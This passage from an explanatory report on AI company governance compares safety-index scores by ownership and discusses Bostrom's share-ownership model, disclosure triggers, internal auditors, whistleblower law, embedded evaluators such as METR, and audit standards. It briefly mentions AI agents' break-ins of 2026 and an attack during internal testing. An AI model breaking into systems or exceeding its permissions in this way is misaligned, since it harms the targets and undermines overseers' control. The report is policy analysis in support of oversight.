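| Alibaba Cloud | Listed, through Alibaba | 0.87 | D− |
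| xAI | Private, through SpaceX | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F |

The four listed developers averaged 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28, so listing was essentially unrelated to score. The top two and bottom three developers were all private. Ownership also did not distinguish the companies that kept their promises from those that did not. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

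Changes in companies' scores over time don't clearly show an effect of listing either. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, listed shortly after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in December, and its score then fell from 1.12 to 0.88. But DeepSeek's score fell further, from 1.02 to 0.47, while it was private. xAI's score also fell, from 1.17 to 0.65, before SpaceX listed and after xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey.

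Control by a trust or non-profit looks like a better predictor, since the two developers that have it came first and second. This is partly because the index's governance grade rewards legal structures that put safety ahead of profit, but leaving that grade out makes little difference. Anthropic would score about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1. Selection is again the more serious problem, because people who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic and OpenAI, and they might have published more safety research under any structure.

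The grades are also a limited guide to danger. They depend heavily on what companies disclose, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The evidence was collected before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026 came to light. Even the leaders got only a D+ for their plans to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic have both listed since the experts graded the companies. Moving xAI and Anthropic to the listed group raises its average to 1.40 and lowers the private average to 1.03. Listed developers now appear safer only because a high-scoring company and a low-scoring one changed groups, and both were graded on how they behaved while private.

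## Proposals to make company governance a stronger safeguard

Anthropic and SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, but their founders kept most of the votes. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had gone further, proposing that people and governments all over the world should own and help govern the company that builds the most advanced AI. Other reformers want to change what existing companies must reveal, who inside them can object to a decision, and which outsiders can check it.

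### Bostrom's widely owned company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies build artificial general intelligence under ordinary corporate law. Anyone could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The host government, which he mostly assumes is the United States, would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. It would also promise not to nationalise the company. In one version, the government helps a single company pull far ahead of its rivals, which would let it slow down without losing its lead. In another, several companies compete, much as they do now. Bostrom calls the model close to the status quo and says he has no great conviction about it.

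Part of the proposal's appeal is that the rules are familiar. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. International agreements have been less dependable. Britain helped build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946.

Bostrom also expects shared ownership to reduce the motives for racing or seizing the technology. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American developer would gain from the company's success, and influential investors at home would resist confiscation. He concedes that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

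Bostrom also argues that share ownership would be fairer than a national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that share ownership would be slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

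Those figures measure share ownership, but control of most listed developers is far more concentrated. If one founder has 61% of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, and the other votes are spread as unequally as shares are worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes is between 0.96 and 0.97, no better than for the national project. Even that understates the founder's control, because the other 39% of votes cannot defeat the founder's 61%. Bostrom would also like votes to be widely spread, but his own example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each.

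Wide ownership also does less to protect people outside the company when the shares are unevenly divided. In the earlier example, the expected harm came to $6.25 per person. If everyone on earth owned an equal part of the company, each would gain only $1.25 from the release and would vote against it. But the richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth. If they owned half the company, and it never paid for the harm, they would gain about $62 each on average.

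Bostrom relies on the government to deal with such cases. When readers of the online forum LessWrong objected that the profit motive corrupts people inside companies, he replied that officials and charity executives misuse their positions too. He added that his model gives both the company and the government a veto, while a state project would have only one veto. Having a second veto is an advantage, but it is the government's veto that protects outsiders, and that would exist whoever owned the shares.

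### Reporting without a listing

A much smaller reform would make large private developers publish what listed companies publish. US law already requires unlisted companies to report to the SEC if they have more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who fail a test of wealth or financial expertise. Employees who received shares as pay mostly don't count. A company worth $500 billion with 200 institutional shareholders can therefore avoid this duty.

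In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini proposes additional triggers for disclosure, such as valuation or revenue. A developer that met one would have to publish audited accounts, important contracts and executives' pay, but would not have to sell shares to the public. Moini wrote before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, so among the leading American developers the change would now mainly affect OpenAI. Under the proposal, the public could probably read OpenAI's contract with its safety committee without waiting for an IPO.

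Companies would object that disclosure helps competitors, but the SEC lets them black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they publish. They would also object that large private firms such as Cargill have done no obvious harm by keeping their accounts private. Moini answers that AI developers are different because so many other businesses now depend on their models. Cost is no great obstacle either, since Bostrom estimates that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would spend around $100 million a year complying with a listed company's duties.

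The more serious weakness is that financial reports contain little about danger to the public. Moini accepts this, and calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a rule that would fill some of the gap. Every frontier developer would have to publish regular reports on the risks from its models, and engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. Like mine-safety records, these reports would be most useful if every company had to measure the same things.

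### Stronger checks inside the company

Directors hear about safety mostly from managers. One remedy is to give the board's safety committee its own technical staff, who would receive test results directly and could run their own tests. OpenAI's safety committee has strong formal powers but, as far as outsiders can tell, no technical staff of its own.

A related idea, mentioned in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is that a law could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The largest US banks already have to appoint one. Silicon Valley Bank nevertheless went without one for about eight months of 2022, and collapsed in March 2023.

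Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI has argued that developers also need internal auditors, employees who check whether the company's controls work and who report to the board rather than the chief executive. The reporting line matters because executives may try to delay an investigation. In 2002 the finance chief of the telecoms company WorldCom asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, who reported to him, to delay her investigation of what turned out to be $3.8 billion of false accounting. She took the matter to the board's audit committee instead, and he was later imprisoned.

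The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where all six listed American developers trade, does not. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down and that managers can gain undue influence over it. Auditors trained in accounting could also miss a flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to hire some who understand AI.

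Whistleblowers are a last resort when these channels fail. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors, and the SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. This protection and these rewards help only if the danger also involved misleading investors. California's AI safety law protects employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

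Companies reasonably worry that an aggrieved employee might leak trade secrets or instructions for building something dangerous. A law can reduce that risk by protecting reports to a regulator more strongly than reports to the press. Employees also have some reason to worry that a company will punish them for speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, although the company said it had never done so.

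*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes making objections part of every important decision. Before starting a risky training run or releasing a model, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The company would publish a summary that named the person responsible, but not the challengers, and showed whether that person had overridden a warning.

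Such a record could be used to find scapegoats, or could become paperwork that staff complete after the real decision. To avoid scapegoating, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge whether the person answered warnings properly, not whether the outcome was bad. To check that the record isn't just paperwork, they would count how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also say that the challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. That would be hard to ensure at a company like Anthropic, whose employees own so much of its stock.

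Tying executives' pay to safety, as Microsoft did with cybersecurity in 2024, would give them a financial reason to listen to safety concerns. But they might improve the safety figures without improving safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. An executive whose bonus depends on having few incidents has a similar reason to look less hard for them.

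A developer could reduce this problem by using outsiders' measurements, delaying bonuses by several years, and taking them back after a serious failure. Listed companies already have to recover bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, but no equivalent rule covers incorrect claims about safety.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

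METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customers' data and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This makes it much harder for the company to hide a bad result. METR was the only evaluator with this much freedom in mid-October. Others, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

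Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. When Anthropic went public, it had nearly 900 employees for each evaluator. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work in bigger teams and have legal authority. METR's staff can warn the public but cannot stop a release. Even so, managers may behave more carefully if they don't know which decision the evaluators will examine next.

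Anthropic's choice of the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises a different concern, because the two companies have financial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic says there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' funding, access and reporting. It is discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

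On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. It might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. If a listed signatory falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, its investors might also be able to sue.

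States are starting to require outside checks. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is introducing a registry of AI auditors. Requiring audits matters because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for them. But a required audit may still be a poor one, and a registry will do little to improve quality unless the state can refuse or remove bad auditors.

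### The comparison with financial auditors

Listed companies already pay outsiders to check their accounts, so the financial audit is an obvious model for AI evaluation. However, auditing has much stronger support.

| | Financial audit of a US-listed company | Embedded evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Independent directors | The developer |
| Other business with the company | Mostly forbidden | Allowed |
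| Standards | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | None agreed |
| Who inspects the checker | A public oversight board | No one |
| Liability for careless work | Investors can sue | Unclear |
| If the checker is dissatisfied | The company can lose its listing | Nothing follows automatically |

Financial auditors are far from fully independent, because the companies they audit pay them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $25 million a year for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect auditors. SEC rules also forbid direct business relationships between auditors and the companies they audit, so an accounting firm that had a partnership with Anthropic like Accenture's could not audit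 Anthropic's accounts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and might gain from its recommendations. This calls for some caution, though such people also know best how companies restrict access.

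Accounting standards are harder to copy, because they set out when a company may count a sale as revenue, and there is no comparable rule for when a model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far an auditor has relied on the company's word. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, which involves more access to private information and a review of the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when a model or its safeguards change, since an AI audit can go out of date within days.

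Liability gives financial auditors a strong reason to be careful. Investors who bought shares under a prospectus with false audited accounts can sue the auditor, which must show that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. Someone injured by a model that an evaluator had approved would probably find it much harder to sue. But full liability might drive evaluators away, since one large claim could bankrupt a non-profit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise that would protect AI auditors from liability only if they followed established good practice.

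The last row of the table may matter most. A financial auditor cannot order a company to do anything, but its refusal to approve the accounts has serious consequences. An AI evaluator's refusal would have similarly serious consequences if governments bought only from developers that had passed an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, or if insurers covered only those developers.

### Whether governance can replace regulation

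Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should regulate AI. They thought OpenAI had the best chance of any company to govern itself safely, because its directors owed investors nothing. Toner and McCauley had an interest in blaming the incentives, since their own poor preparation also contributed to Altman's reinstatement. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against their view, but no law would have stopped the company from going ahead with the model.

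The best argument for relying on company governance is that it can respond faster than regulation. Bostrom says that officials may take years to write a rule, while AI could change greatly in months. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders on the spot have to use their judgement. If he is right, much will depend on the character and competence of the people in charge, and on the people who can overrule them. That supports having good governance as well as regulation, because a regulator would still depend on the company for much of its information.

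Amodei also wants compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the FAA oversees aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A middle course between voluntary checks and direct government regulation would let the industry write binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as US stockbrokers do. An article in Lawfare says the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body of this kind for AI, and that critics expect the industry to capture it. The article proposes to limit that danger through the body's governance and the supervising agency's power to hear appeals.

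Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI, whether or not it is listed. Many proposals instead cover individual models above a certain size. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for example, set its threshold at 10^26 calculations in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below this threshold, although it outperformed many larger models at coding.

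Regulating the whole company would also cover dangers that have little to do with a particular model, such as someone stealing a research secret or the company quietly abolishing a safety committee. The law could turn checks that a founder can now withdraw into legal duties, by requiring the company to appoint a chief risk officer, admit auditors, and report incidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

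A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few developers spend this much that any evasion would be obvious. *Position* (2026), by Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also favours some regulation of whole companies. It warns that such regulation can become box-ticking, and that licences may protect established developers from new competitors.

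A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers below the threshold, or to models that anyone can download and modify. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models to defend it.
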